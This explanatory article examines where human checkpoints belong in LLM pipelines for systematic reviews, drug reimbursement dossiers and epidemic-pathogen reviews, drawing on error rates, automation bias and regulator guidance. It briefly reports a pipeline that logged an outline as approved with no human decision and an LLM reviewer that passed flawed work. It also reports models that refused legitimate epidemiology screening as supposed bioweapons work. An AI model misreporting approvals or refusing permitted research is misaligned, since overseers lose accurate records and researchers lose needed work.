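# Human review checkpoints in LLM-based scientific and regulatory question answering

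## How automated research answering works and where people check it

Automated research answering uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions from scientific studies or official documents. An LLM is trained on text and produces answers, summaries or structured data in response to instructions. It can do work that trained people have done by hand: finding the studies on a treatment, copying out their numbers, looking up what a regulation requires and drafting the answer. The software usually runs as a pipeline, a fixed series of automated steps, each using the output of the one before. A checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a named person must examine an output before anyone uses it.

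The strictest way to answer a research question is a systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all research on the question by a method fixed in advance. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs from the literature search to a finished manuscript. It puts a traditional review at about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks, and estimates that model fees for a small review of five to ten studies would be $15–30. The fee estimate is based on price lists, not actual bills, but even if it is far off, human time would still be nearly all of the cost. The main design choice is therefore where to use that time.

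### One question through the pipeline

A user might ask a pipeline whether statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, raise the risk of liver injury. The pipeline takes the question through much the same steps that Cochrane, the international network that sets standards for health reviews, teaches to human reviewers.

In the framing step, the model turns the question as typed into a structured version that specifies the patients, drugs, comparison, outcomes, and rules for which studies count. The phrase "liver injury" is likely to cause trouble here because it can mean either a raised enzyme on a blood test or liver failure. If the model settles on the blood test, it answers a different question from the one the prescriber had in mind. *ARISMA* (Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, lets the model suggest framings but calls for people to set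 the final wording, since all later validation depends on it.

Next, the model turns the structured question into search strings for databases such as PubMed, and the pipeline returns a deduplicated list of titles and abstracts. The typical error is a missing synonym. For example, a string built on "statin" and "liver injury" can miss a trial that mentions only "simvastatin" and "transaminase elevation". Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour cite a test in which a model trained on 10,346 registered review searches wrote strings with a median sensitivity of 85%, so a typical string missed about one relevant study in seven. They ask the team to list in advance some studies that any good search must find, and to reject a string that misses them. Software faults can also cause omissions. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) audited two runs of their own review pipeline and found that one had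 captured only the first five or six records of most queries because a web-fetching tool cut the result pages short.

For abstract screening, the model receives the rules and each title and abstract, and returns include, exclude or uncertain, often with a sentence of reasons. With statins, it could easily exclude a large heart trial because the abstract reports only heart attacks, even though the full text contains a table of liver tests. Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022) tells human screeners to remove obviously irrelevant studies at this stage "but be inclusive". Human screeners also miss relevant studies, as Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) found in their randomized trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*.

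The remaining records go to full-text reading, where the model receives the whole paper and should return a yes or no with a supporting passage. Sometimes the model returns no usable decision. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) ran 22 openly available models on material from a real review. The larger models nearly always gave a clear yes or no, but the rate could fall to around 40% for smaller models and for those that can take in less text at once.

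Data extraction means copying specified facts and numbers from studies into a structured table. The model receives the included papers and a blank form, and fills in the number of patients per group, the number of liver injury cases and the length of follow-up. Errors at this step look like ordinary numbers. Lin and Yeh mention values taken from the wrong table, and confusion between all the patients a trial randomized and only those who followed the protocol. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single model, asked once for the results of a lung cancer trial, filled 55.6% of the survival cells correctly. In one subgroup it swapped the medians of the two treatment arms, 10.2 and 8.4 months. This reversed which treatment appeared better, making it a material error, meaning one large enough to change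 the conclusion.

Extraction accuracy depends heavily on the data field. In Zabaleta and Lin's test, accuracy was 0.97 for publication year, but the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that human annotators had marked. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a newer system, about 70% of entries both matched the reference answers and came with an excerpt that software could locate in the paper. An excerpt can appear in the paper without supporting the extracted value.

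To judge study quality, the model receives the paper and a checklist for risk of bias, meaning the ways a study can mislead. For a statin study, the checklist covers whether chance decided who took the drug and whether the people reading the liver tests knew who had taken it. The model judges each point. In PARIS, this step went wrong when the pipeline's built-in reviewer, itself an LLM, accepted a score for the structure of the whole collection of papers as a proxy for risk of bias, which the score does not measure.

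Ordinary statistical software usually combines the results by calculating a pooled estimate from the extraction table. The arithmetic is dependable, but the table may contain errors. For example, if a statin trial published its heart and liver results in separate papers, a pipeline that treats each paper as a study may count the same patients twice. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires grouping all reports of a study for this reason.

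In the last step, the model receives the pooled estimate, the tables and the supporting passages, and writes an answer with citations. It tends to overgeneralize at this step. For example, it may turn results from two-year trials in middle-aged adults into "statins do not harm the liver". Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which LLM summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to contain overly broad generalizations.

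### Answering from retrieved documents

Writing from supplied passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, and many question-answering tools do little else. A tool for questions about drug labels or manufacturing rules can find text and write an answer from it without screening or pooling.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, built a small system of this kind to answer scientists' questions about published papers. The software converts each sentence in the papers into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way and picks the sentences whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. It then adds key phrases from those sentences to the question and searches again, until it has 60 sentences.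 The model receives the question and these sentences, with instructions to answer only from the sentences and to cite them.

In their notation, retrieval is R(q, D) → C and generation is G(q, C) → a, where q is the question, D the documents, C the selected passages and a the answer. The answer draws on the documents only through C, so if C lacks the one passage on liver failure, even a faithful answer will omit liver failure. Their system also invented page numbers, journal names and author details for real papers, so the instruction does not guarantee faithfulness.

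### Why the position of a check matters

Suppose that 20 studies bear on the statin question. The search finds 18, abstract screening keeps 17 and full-text reading keeps 16. A reviewer at the end receives tables of 16 studies and cannot tell from them that four are missing. Now suppose that abstract screening also let through 30 irrelevant papers. Full-text reading removes most of them, and the rest become apparent at extraction, when a paper turns out to have no liver results.

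A wrong inclusion can still be corrected because later steps handle the item again. No later step receives a wrongly excluded item, so someone has to go back to recover it. In one PARIS run, a quality report produced before any writing began listed nine works that several included papers cited but the search had missed. The researcher ordered a second search, which added seven studies from reference lists. A wrong number falls between these two errors because it stays in the table, but only a person who opens the source paper will see that it is wrong.

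Errors also accumulate. Lin and Yeh calculate that if each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). They consider this figure much too low, since people correct some errors along the way and the statistical steps add no LLM errors. A team would need a working pipeline to measure how much it gains by moving a check earlier.

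Screening studies report two measures because missing a relevant item and keeping an irrelevant one are different errors. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that a step keeps. Precision is the share of kept items that are relevant. Say 1,000 abstracts include 20 relevant ones, and a model keeps 50, of which 19 are relevant. Recall is 19/20, or 95%, and precision is 19/50, or 38%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.54 in this example. If a stricter model keeps 18 abstracts, of which 16 are relevant, its recall is 80%, its precision 89% and its F1 0.84.

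The stricter model has a much higher F1, but it is the worse choice for the statin question because it misses four studies instead of one so that someone has 32 fewer abstracts to read. Ren and colleagues' results on 213 eligible lung cancer trials provide a real example. Their system with an F1 of 0.955 had a recall of 0.926, so it missed about 16 trials. Another version had an F1 of only 0.874 but a recall of 0.995, and missed about one.

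### Forms of review

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body that writes guidance on drug safety, says in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that risk should determine where, when, how and how much humans oversee a process. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes CIOMS's two broad categories: "human-in-the-loop", where person and machine reach the decision together, and "human-on-the-loop", where the machine returns a result and a person checks it. These categories are rather coarse for design purposes because they don't specify what the reviewer sees, which affects what the reviewer can catch.

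| Form of review | What the person does | What the person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the next step | Accepts, changes or rejects one step's output before the pipeline continues | The intermediate list or table, with exclusions if the system shows them | Errors that later steps will add |
| Verification of every item | Compares each record or value with its source | Each item beside the original text | Studies that the search never found |
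| Final review | Reads the finished answer | The conclusion and its citations | Excluded studies and, often, the extraction table |
| Random sampling | Checks a share of items drawn by chance | An estimate of the error rate | Most of the individual errors |
| Escalation | Checks only items chosen by uncertainty, disagreement or stakes | The doubtful or weighty cases | Mistakes made with confidence |
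| Audit after release | Reconstructs a finished run from its records | The whole path, as far as the system logged it | Unlogged steps, and any harm already done |

In stage-gated review, a person approves the work after several steps of the pipeline. A pipeline can include these checkpoints without a person making the decisions. PARIS, for example, stops at three points for a researcher's decision. In one run, the researcher handed the borderline studies back to the model with the instruction "decide yourself". In the other, the run tracker listed the outline as approved, but the outline file was still marked as awaiting approval and the log recorded no decision.

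Checking every item is the most thorough form of verification but also the most tedious, so guidelines limit full checks to certain items. Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour accept a quick check for descriptive fields such as country or study design, but they require a human reviewer to check every number that enters the synthesis against the source document.

Final review has the opposite problem, because reviewers see too little. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten experienced scientists to criticize answers about the scientists' own papers. Only one noticed invented citation details unprompted. With a structured list of questions, eight did according to the paper's table, though its text names five. The system used a small and now old model, so its error rate means little today. The scientists' failure to notice the invented details is still relevant, because it was a limitation of the reviewers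 rather than the model.

Rechecking a sample of excluded records takes little work and can show that recall is lower than it seemed. Zabaleta and Lin chose a screening set-up with perfect recall on their test records, accepting a precision of only 0.275. They then rechecked 500 of the 36,816 records it had excluded and found that two (0.4%) were wrongly excluded. At that rate, the set-up would have lost about 147 records and found 1,819, which would put recall at about 93% rather than 100%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two errors, and the 95% interval for the number of lost records is roughly 20 to 530.

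Escalation promises the largest savings, but its success depends on the signal that selects cases for review. Ren and colleagues extracted 804 results from cancer trials and had the system label its confidence in each. Before any human check, 690 were correct and 114 were wrong. The 63 low- and medium-confidence results contained 43 of the errors, so a reviewer who looked only at those would have missed the other 71. The team therefore also flagged confident results that came from poor figures or from conflicting versions of a publication, which covered 50 more errors. That left 21 errors and an accuracy of 97%, assuming reviewers correct every error in the results they check. Three of the authors work for HopeAI, whose model was part of the test.

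An audit can find errors that all the other checks missed. Cruz and colleagues compared the files from a finished run and found that the pipeline had dropped two accepted studies and added one duplicate while merging its tables. The built-in reviewer had passed the manuscript. The same run had also discarded records as off-topic without logging them, so no audit can determine whether any of them belonged in the review.

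### Automation bias

All six forms depend on a person noticing an error when they look at it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Suppose ten of 100 extracted values are wrong. A reviewer who reads the papers before seeing the model's values finds nine of the errors, but if shown the model's values first, the same reviewer finds only six, missing three more because of automation bias.

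Measured effects can be much larger. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but even their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. It also notes that users overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, which is a direct concern for escalation.

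Cochrane requires at least two people to decide independently whether to include a study, so that neither relies on the other's answer. Applying this rule to an LLM could keep reviewers from relying on the model's answer, but they would have to judge each study before seeing that answer, which would take up much of the time saved.

Adding a person does not necessarily improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which clinicians working with AI diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Lin and Yeh concede that the human decision points in their pipeline are better understood as a way to build trust than as a proven way to improve quality.

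Anyone assessing a particular system therefore needs to know who checks what, which decisions wait for a person, and how much time and money the checking takes. Published descriptions can be vague on all three. Lin and Yeh's text includes the interpretation of results among five mandatory human decisions, but their table of stages omits it and instead has a person review flagged extraction values. The text also requires an expert to refine the search strategy, but the table marks the search as needing no human decision. The $15–30 covers the model's fees and excludes people's time.

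## Evidence for drug reimbursement: one final review or several earlier ones

Health systems use health technology assessment (HTA) to decide whether to pay for a treatment. The company that makes a drug submits a dossier of evidence for the drug's benefits and often for its value for money. A typical dossier contains a systematic review of the trials, a statistical comparison with existing treatments and, where the payer considers cost, an economic model. LLMs can help with all of these, so the company has to decide where its own experts will check the work.

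### How a single error can change a payment decision

A new drug is measured against a comparator, which should usually be the treatment doctors would otherwise prescribe. The Evidence Base, a news site on health evidence, reports that Canada's Drug Agency judges a drug's benefits and harms against the treatments used in Canadian practice. An LLM that takes its comparator from an older trial could easily pick a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

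The choice affects the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of a drug divided by the extra health it brings:

ICER = (cost of new drug − cost of comparator) / (QALYs with new drug − QALYs with comparator)

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the patient's state of health. Suppose treatment with a new cancer drug costs €90,000 and yields 2 QALYs. Chemotherapy costs €50,000 and yields 1 QALY, so the new drug costs €40,000 per additional QALY. But if doctors now use an immunotherapy that costs €75,000 and yields 1.75 QALYs, the correct figure is €15,000 / 0.25, or €60,000 per additional QALY. A payer with a limit of €50,000 per QALY should then reject the drug, but would accept it if the dossier compared it with chemotherapy, even if every number in the dossier were accurate.

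An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. Cancer trials often report both overall survival and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Suppose a drug delays progression by eight months but extends life by only three. If the extraction table lists the eight months as the gain in overall survival, the economic model will use a survival benefit more than twice the true one.

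How much an error matters also depends on the country. Wieseler (2025), in slides for the German HTA institute IQWiG, notes that some EU countries base decisions on added clinical benefit and others on cost-effectiveness, and that some have limited access to newer treatments. Countries may therefore need different comparators and outcomes. The EU now assesses some new drugs jointly, but according to IQWiG's *European health technology assessment*, these joint clinical assessments only describe the evidence, and each country still judges the added benefit itself. One dossier can therefore inform decisions in many countries, and an error in it may affect only some of them.

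### Four ways to place the checks

Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues compared four ways of placing expert checks in this work in *Where must the human remain in the loop?*. They presented the results in November 2026 at the European conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They used 100 intermediate outputs from an AI-assisted health technology assessment (HTA) workflow, drawn from 10 scenarios that each paired a cancer product with a use. The outputs covered five tasks: framing the question, extracting evidence, assessing comparators and endpoints, tracing claims to their citations, and a final review of what was material.

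Expert review found 60 outputs correct and 40 wrong, with 14 material errors, 21 moderate and 5 minor. The team had specified in advance which checkpoint could reasonably identify each type of error, and used these assumptions to work out which errors would remain under each strategy. Midpoint review took place after evidence extraction and the alignment of comparators and endpoints. Stage-gated review placed checks at several steps that affect the decision.

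| Strategy | Errors left | Material errors left | Material errors caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 40 | 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 26 |
| Final review only | 24 | 1 | 13 of 14 | 3 of 26 |
| Midpoint review | 14 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 26 |
| Stage-gated review | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 26 of 26 |

Final review cut errors by 40% overall, catching 93% of the material errors but only 12% of the others. At least 18 of the 23 non-material errors it missed were moderate, since only five errors were minor.

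The earlier checks added very little for material errors, because final review missed only one. In another 100 outputs, it could easily have missed none or three. In this dataset, the case for stage-gated review therefore depends mainly on moderate and minor errors. These may still deserve attention, particularly in a joint dossier, where an error that is moderate for one payer could be material for another.

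The comparison between final and midpoint review is more useful to a company that can do only one check. Moving that check from the end to the midpoint raised the number of errors caught from 16 to 26. But a midpoint reviewer cannot catch errors that the pipeline makes later, such as a wrong citation in the finished text. None of the 14 errors that remained after midpoint review was material, but a material error could remain in another dossier. Some reviews of epidemic pathogens use people even earlier than the midpoint, to screen studies before a model reads them.

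### What the assumptions decide

The team assumed the catch rates in this experiment and did not measure how many errors reviewers would find at each checkpoint. If the team matched every type of error to at least one stage gate, the zero for stage-gated review follows from that matching. The experiment therefore shows what the placement of checks would achieve if reviewers caught everything they were supposed to catch.

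Real reviewers are unlikely to catch every error the team expected them to catch, judging by the invented citation details that scientists overlooked in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' test. If reviewers caught 70% of those expected errors, final review would leave about 29 of the 40 errors (40 − 0.7 × 16) and midpoint review about 22. Stage-gated review would leave 12 if each error had only one chance of being caught. About five material errors would remain after final review and about four after midpoint review. The strategies would rank the same, but none would eliminate material errors.

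Lower catch rates also make a second check more valuable. Under the team's all-or-nothing assumptions, adding a final review to a midpoint review achieves little, because midpoint review has already caught every material error and final review catches only three of the others. The two together would leave 11 to 14 errors. With 70% catch rates, however, 13 of the material errors would have two chances of being caught. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, about 1.5 material errors would survive (13 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3), compared with about four after midpoint review alone. The experiment may understate the benefit of repeated checks for material errors. The gain would probably be smaller than this calculation suggests, since a final reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the tables may look at them less carefully.

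The order could reverse if reviewers are better at one checkpoint than at another. A midpoint reviewer might check extraction tables badly because the work is tedious. If the final reviewer caught every error expected at that stage, the midpoint reviewer would have to catch 62% of the errors expected at the midpoint (16 of 26) to do equally well overall, and 93% of the material ones (13 of 14) to do equally well on material errors.

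The count of 40 errors is uncertain because it includes only those that experts found when classifying the outputs. Dhaundiyal and colleagues say future studies should assess dual adjudication, in which two people judge each output. This suggests that they did not use it here. Their abstract does not name the model, so the 40% error rate is a poor guide to other systems.

The team also reports that stage-gated review needed more "expert touchpoints", but didn't measure how many hours these took, so the extra time needed to catch 14 more errors than midpoint review is unknown. All six authors work for Evalueserve, which sells such services and so has a commercial interest in expert review. They call the evaluation exploratory and ask for studies of real-world timing and of the trade-off between expert effort and errors avoided. They conclude that a "Human-in-the-Lead" model, in which experts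 control progress at key decisions, "may be more appropriate" than passive final review. The results support testing this model but don't establish how well it works.

### What HTA bodies ask for

Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies want people to stay involved when companies use AI, but they mostly don't specify at which stages people should check the work. In England, the main document is *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, last reviewed in August 2024. It comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service. NICE wants any use of AI to be based on "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement", with a "capable and informed human in the loop". Companies must declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and report how they applied it, including the human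 input. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

NICE treats estimating how the effects of treatments compare as a higher-risk use. For this use, it wants companies to test how sensitive the results are, check them against other suitable methods and present them alongside the clinical evidence. A company could do all of this at the end of the project, because NICE does not say when a person must approve the choice of comparator or the extracted data.

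NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) comes closer to naming the steps for human review. This report from NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory recommends human oversight "at critical stages" of an economic evaluation. It suggests that HTA experts could help conceptualize, design and validate the model, and adapt it to another country. The report is not formal policy, though NICE plans to add the report's principles to the position statement.

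One of the laboratory's tests shows why the timing of a check matters. Estima Scientific, a partner company, used an AI tool to rebuild a published NICE model from a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs. A line-by-line human check found only three errors in 1,500 lines of code, yet total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% when the tool ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The cost-effectiveness conclusion stayed the same, but NICE warns that deviations of this size could materially affect results in other cases.

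Estima attributed most of the difference to assumptions and modeling approaches rather than coding errors. Both language models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the cause. A reviewer who checks whether the code runs as written can easily miss an assumption that an economist would reject. NICE recommends both line-by-line checks and economist input at key decision points, particularly where the model depends on a pivotal assumption. The Estima result is better evidence for an early checkpoint than the ISPOR simulation in one respect, because it comes from a model that a tool built. But it covers only one model, and nobody tested whether an early check would have removed the difference.

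The time savings are uncertain too. The tool took 24 minutes to run this model on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but NICE says it does not yet know whether the savings remain once human work is counted. In a separate exercise on adapting a model to the UK, NICE recommends that future tests record the hours people spend.

Canada's Drug Agency (2025) adopted all of NICE's positions with minor additions. It discusses possible uses of AI, from writing search strategies to building economic models, and considers AI less well established for data extraction and meta-analysis code than for searching and screening. It does not, however, require people to check extraction more closely.

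The law firm Smart & Biggar notes that in July 2026 the agency published further guidance on using AI to turn unstructured health data, such as doctors' notes, into evidence. In *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, McCool reports that the agency expects active oversight throughout evidence generation rather than "cursory sign off" at the end. The agency also expects companies to consider how extraction errors could affect the intended analysis. This is the clearest objection to a token final review from any of these bodies, but it covers only one kind of evidence.

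The EU's principles apply to the whole dossier for a joint clinical assessment. The HTA Coordination Group, which represents the member states, adopted them on July 15, 2026, according to Cytel's *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026). McCool's *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment* quotes the group's requirement that "human oversight should be maintained throughout any steps which are assisted by AI". The group also writes that no step "should be fully automated without a human being ultimately responsible" for quality and accuracy. This second statement is weaker because a company could read it as allowing full automation if a named person takes responsibility.

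The group does list steps where companies must document their use of AI, for example finding and screening studies, extracting data, judging risk of bias, analyzing results or writing the report. Companies should also record their prompts in case assessors ask for them. Assessors have had little time to show how much oversight they will accept in practice. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reports that 18 joint assessments had started and one had been completed by late June 2026.

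None of these bodies has a binding list of steps that a person must approve. A company that carefully reviews only the finished dossier could probably satisfy NICE's position statement if it reported this openly. It would have more difficulty in the EU, where oversight has to cover every AI-assisted step, though the company can still choose whether to check every extracted value, a sample or only the values that the software flags. More specific rules may follow in England, where NICE is developing a framework with guidance for high-priority uses of AI.

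## Reviews of epidemic pathogens: people screen first, models read next

When an outbreak starts, health agencies need to know how fast the disease is likely to spread and how many patients may die. They take such figures from earlier research, including the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) and the incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms). The Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group (PERG) at Imperial College London collects these parameters in systematic reviews of nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers likely to cause epidemics. The group started in 2019 and had published five of the nine reviews by March 2026.

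That month, *AgentSLR* (Padarha, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) described a pipeline that does most of this work without people. Some of the researchers also work on PERG's reviews. They tested a checkpoint where people screen the abstracts before a model reads the full papers, which is earlier than the midpoint review in the drug reimbursement experiment.

### The pipeline and its test data

AgentSLR searches three databases, removes duplicates and downloads the papers that are free to read. A language model screens titles and abstracts, with instructions to include a paper when in doubt. Text-recognition software then converts the PDFs to plain text, and the model screens the full texts by stricter rules. A paper must contain data that a reviewer could extract, and the model excludes reports on fewer than ten patients.

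The language model extracts data by filling in forms for parameters, outbreaks and transmission models, which are equations or simulations of how a disease spreads. The software rejects any entry that does not fit the form. A language model then drafts a report, criticizes the draft and revises it, for five rounds.

By default, no person intervenes. But the code repository, OxRML's *AgentSLR*, lets a team run each stage separately and saves the results between stages, so people could correct the list of included papers before extraction starts.

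PERG's own decisions served as the reference standard, the answers counted as correct. The dataset has 16,248 article records with PERG's labels, up from 15,781 in an earlier version. These records are about 27% of those PERG considered for seven pathogens, because the pipeline could download only open-access papers. This restriction probably did not inflate the results. The team obtained 1,004 paywalled papers through university access, and the model screened their full texts slightly better than those of a matched open-access sample (F1 of 0.92 against 0.86).

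The team compared five language models: gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, GLM-4.7 from Z.AI, and DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, which the team attributes to filters that misclassified epidemiology as bioweapons work. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. Two later papers on epidemiological literature, discussed below, test tasks other than screening.

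### Three ways to screen

The screening comparison used gpt-oss-120b, the smallest of the five models. In the fully automated design, it screened the abstracts and then the full texts of the papers it had kept. In the human-first design, it read only papers whose abstracts PERG's reviewers had accepted. In direct reading, it skipped the abstracts and screened every full text. The last two columns of the table are estimated from the published scores.

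| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relevant papers kept (estimate) | Irrelevant papers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 65% | 97% |
| Human-first | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 86% | 98% |
| Direct reading | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 86% | 92% |

Direct reading took 9.55 hours of screening time instead of 4.16. It also raised the cost of text conversion from $36.6 to $303.2, because the software had to convert every paper instead of about one in eight.

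On the published scores, the human-first design is the best of the three, with slightly higher recall than direct reading. But human screening can't have raised recall. Padarha and colleagues define recall in the usual way, and every paper in PERG's final set had passed PERG's abstract screening. In both designs, then, whether a relevant paper is included depends only on the model's reading of the full text. If the model made the same full-text decisions in both, recall should be identical.

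The scores make sense if each "recall" is the average of two rates, the share of relevant papers kept and the share of irrelevant papers rejected:

reported recall = (relevant papers kept + irrelevant papers rejected) / 2

The team averages F1 over included and excluded papers in this way. If it also averages precision and recall, one set of underlying rates reproduces all nine scores in the table to within about a hundredth. These rates imply that about 5% of the papers were relevant, close to the 4% in PERG's own reviews.

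The fully automated design lost about 35% of the relevant papers, more than the 19% implied by its recall of 0.81. A typical PERG review extracts data from 395 papers, so the pipeline would miss about 140 of them. A system that rejected every paper would still score 0.5 on this recall measure. GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 in the fully automated design and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.56, which suggests that both missed most of the relevant papers.

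The human-first design and direct reading both avoid the loss at the abstract stage. The main difference is that direct reading wrongly includes about four times as many irrelevant papers. Wrong inclusions are the easier error to correct later, which is a reason to prefer direct reading wherever a team can get the full texts.

People can screen a paywalled paper by its abstract, but a model cannot read the paper until someone obtains it. Even a subscription may not be enough. Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026) built their tool to run on local computers because, as *EpiLens* notes, some publishers forbid sending licensed papers to outside AI services.

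### How much of the gain is built in

PERG's reviewers had an advantage over other reviewers in this test because their abstract decisions came from the same reviews as the final labels. If they rejected the abstract of a relevant paper, the reference standard labels that paper irrelevant, so the test could not count it as a miss.

Reviewers on a new project would miss some relevant papers. If a single reviewer missed 13%, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, the human-first design would keep about 75% of relevant papers (0.86 × 0.87). It would lose about half of its gain over full automation and keep fewer relevant papers than direct reading. If two reviewers missed papers independently and either one could keep a paper in, they would together miss less than 2% (0.13 × 0.13), and the design would again keep about 85%. PERG uses two reviewers, so its results provide little evidence of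 how well one would do.

The same labels put direct reading at a disadvantage. PERG might reject a paper because its abstract describes only how a hospital treated its Ebola patients, even though a table in the paper gives their incubation periods. If a model read the whole paper and correctly included it, the test would count that as an error. Padarha and colleagues recognize that abstract screening can discard such papers. Experts could estimate how often this happened by checking a sample of the papers that only direct reading included.

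### Why extraction still needs supervision

Extraction is harder to score than screening because one paper can contain many estimates. The team checked whether the pipeline identified the kinds of data in a paper and produced the right number of records, and whether the fields in matched records agreed with PERG's. They then averaged the F1 scores for the three checks.

No model averaged more than 0.63 for parameters, while the best averages were 0.85 for transmission models and 0.77 for outbreaks. The tests used only papers that both PERG and the pipeline had included, so the scores don't account for any data the pipeline lost during screening.

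The model gpt-oss-120b recognized 92% of the parameter types that PERG had found, but produced only 47% of the expected records. In the matched records, the parameter value agreed with PERG's in only 14–23% of cases, depending on the pathogen.

Strict scoring may partly explain why those last figures make the output look nearly useless. The software accepted only exact matches, so it could mark the same number in a different format as wrong. Six epidemiologists therefore checked a sample of gpt-oss-120b's extractions against the papers and judged 81% of the parameter values correct.

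| Data type | F1 against PERG's data | Extractions judged relevant | Fields judged correct | Competence rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.59 | 66% | 77% | 4.2 |
| Outbreaks | 0.70 | 61% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Transmission models | 0.75 | 40% | 83% | 2.8 |

The experts judged fields only in extractions they considered relevant. Only parameters reached a rating of 4, which meant that the experts could use the system "with moderate supervision / secondary screening". The samples were small, with 62 completed forms for parameters, 50 for transmission models and 31 for outbreaks.

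Transmission models have the best F1 in the table but the worst expert ratings. One likely reason is that the pipeline lists too many. It found nearly all the transmission models that PERG had recorded, but produced almost twice as many records as PERG did. An expert who opens one record at a time sees the extra records directly, whereas the averaged F1 also rises when the pipeline correctly identifies which papers contain a transmission model.

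Padarha and colleagues conclude that people should stay in charge of extraction because the pipeline lacks the context that epidemiologists have when they read a paper. It confused the attack rate, the share of a population that becomes infected during an outbreak, with the share that has antibodies. It also sometimes mixed up a paper's new findings with results cited from earlier work, which could make one estimate look like two independent ones. Its Ebola report lists 1,104 outbreak records from 490 publications, far more than the number of distinct Ebola outbreaks, because many papers describe the same ones.

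The team also argues that a better model would not solve the problem, because all five models had similar difficulty with parameters. Papers often give a central estimate and a range without saying whether they are, for instance, a mean and a standard deviation, so even a human reader has to guess. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the difficulty. But results from five models of roughly the same period cannot establish that later models would have the same difficulty, and errors in the reference standard would also lower all five models' scores.

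Such errors clearly exist. Of PERG's 229 records of Zika transmission models, 53 contained values that its own form should not have allowed, and the team removed them before scoring. A later study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how much reviewers disagree. Two human reviewers working independently agreed only 74% of the time, and a third person settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0, which extracted 21 fields from each of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations, matched the human answers 78% and 82% of the time, respectively.

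If the third person always sided with one of the two reviewers, the average reviewer matched the final answer in 87% of cases (the 74% where both agreed plus half of the remaining 26%). GPT-5.0 scored lower than that, even though it received partial credit for incomplete answers, so the results do not show that it beat the reviewers. Both models are older than GPT-5.2, so the study does not show whether extraction has improved since AgentSLR.

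Cinar and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement between models could be used to trigger human review. The two models agreed on only 49% of the answers about authors' detailed disciplines, and their accuracy on that field was below 40%. They agreed on 99% of the answers about reporting protocols, and 98% of those were correct. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss any error that both models share.

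Perri and colleagues conclude from research on priority pathogens that extraction is the main bottleneck and that models remain unreliable without oversight. Their tool, released in October 2026, mostly sorts papers into categories and leaves interpretation to researchers. It labeled 53% of papers linked to reproduction numbers and 15% of those linked to fatality risks as based on transmission models, compared with 62% and 24% in manual labeling. Both of the tool's figures are nine points too low, so the gap between the groups is unchanged. A researcher comparing the groups would therefore reach the right answer, but an agency that needs the reproduction number itself couldn't count on errors canceling out in this way.

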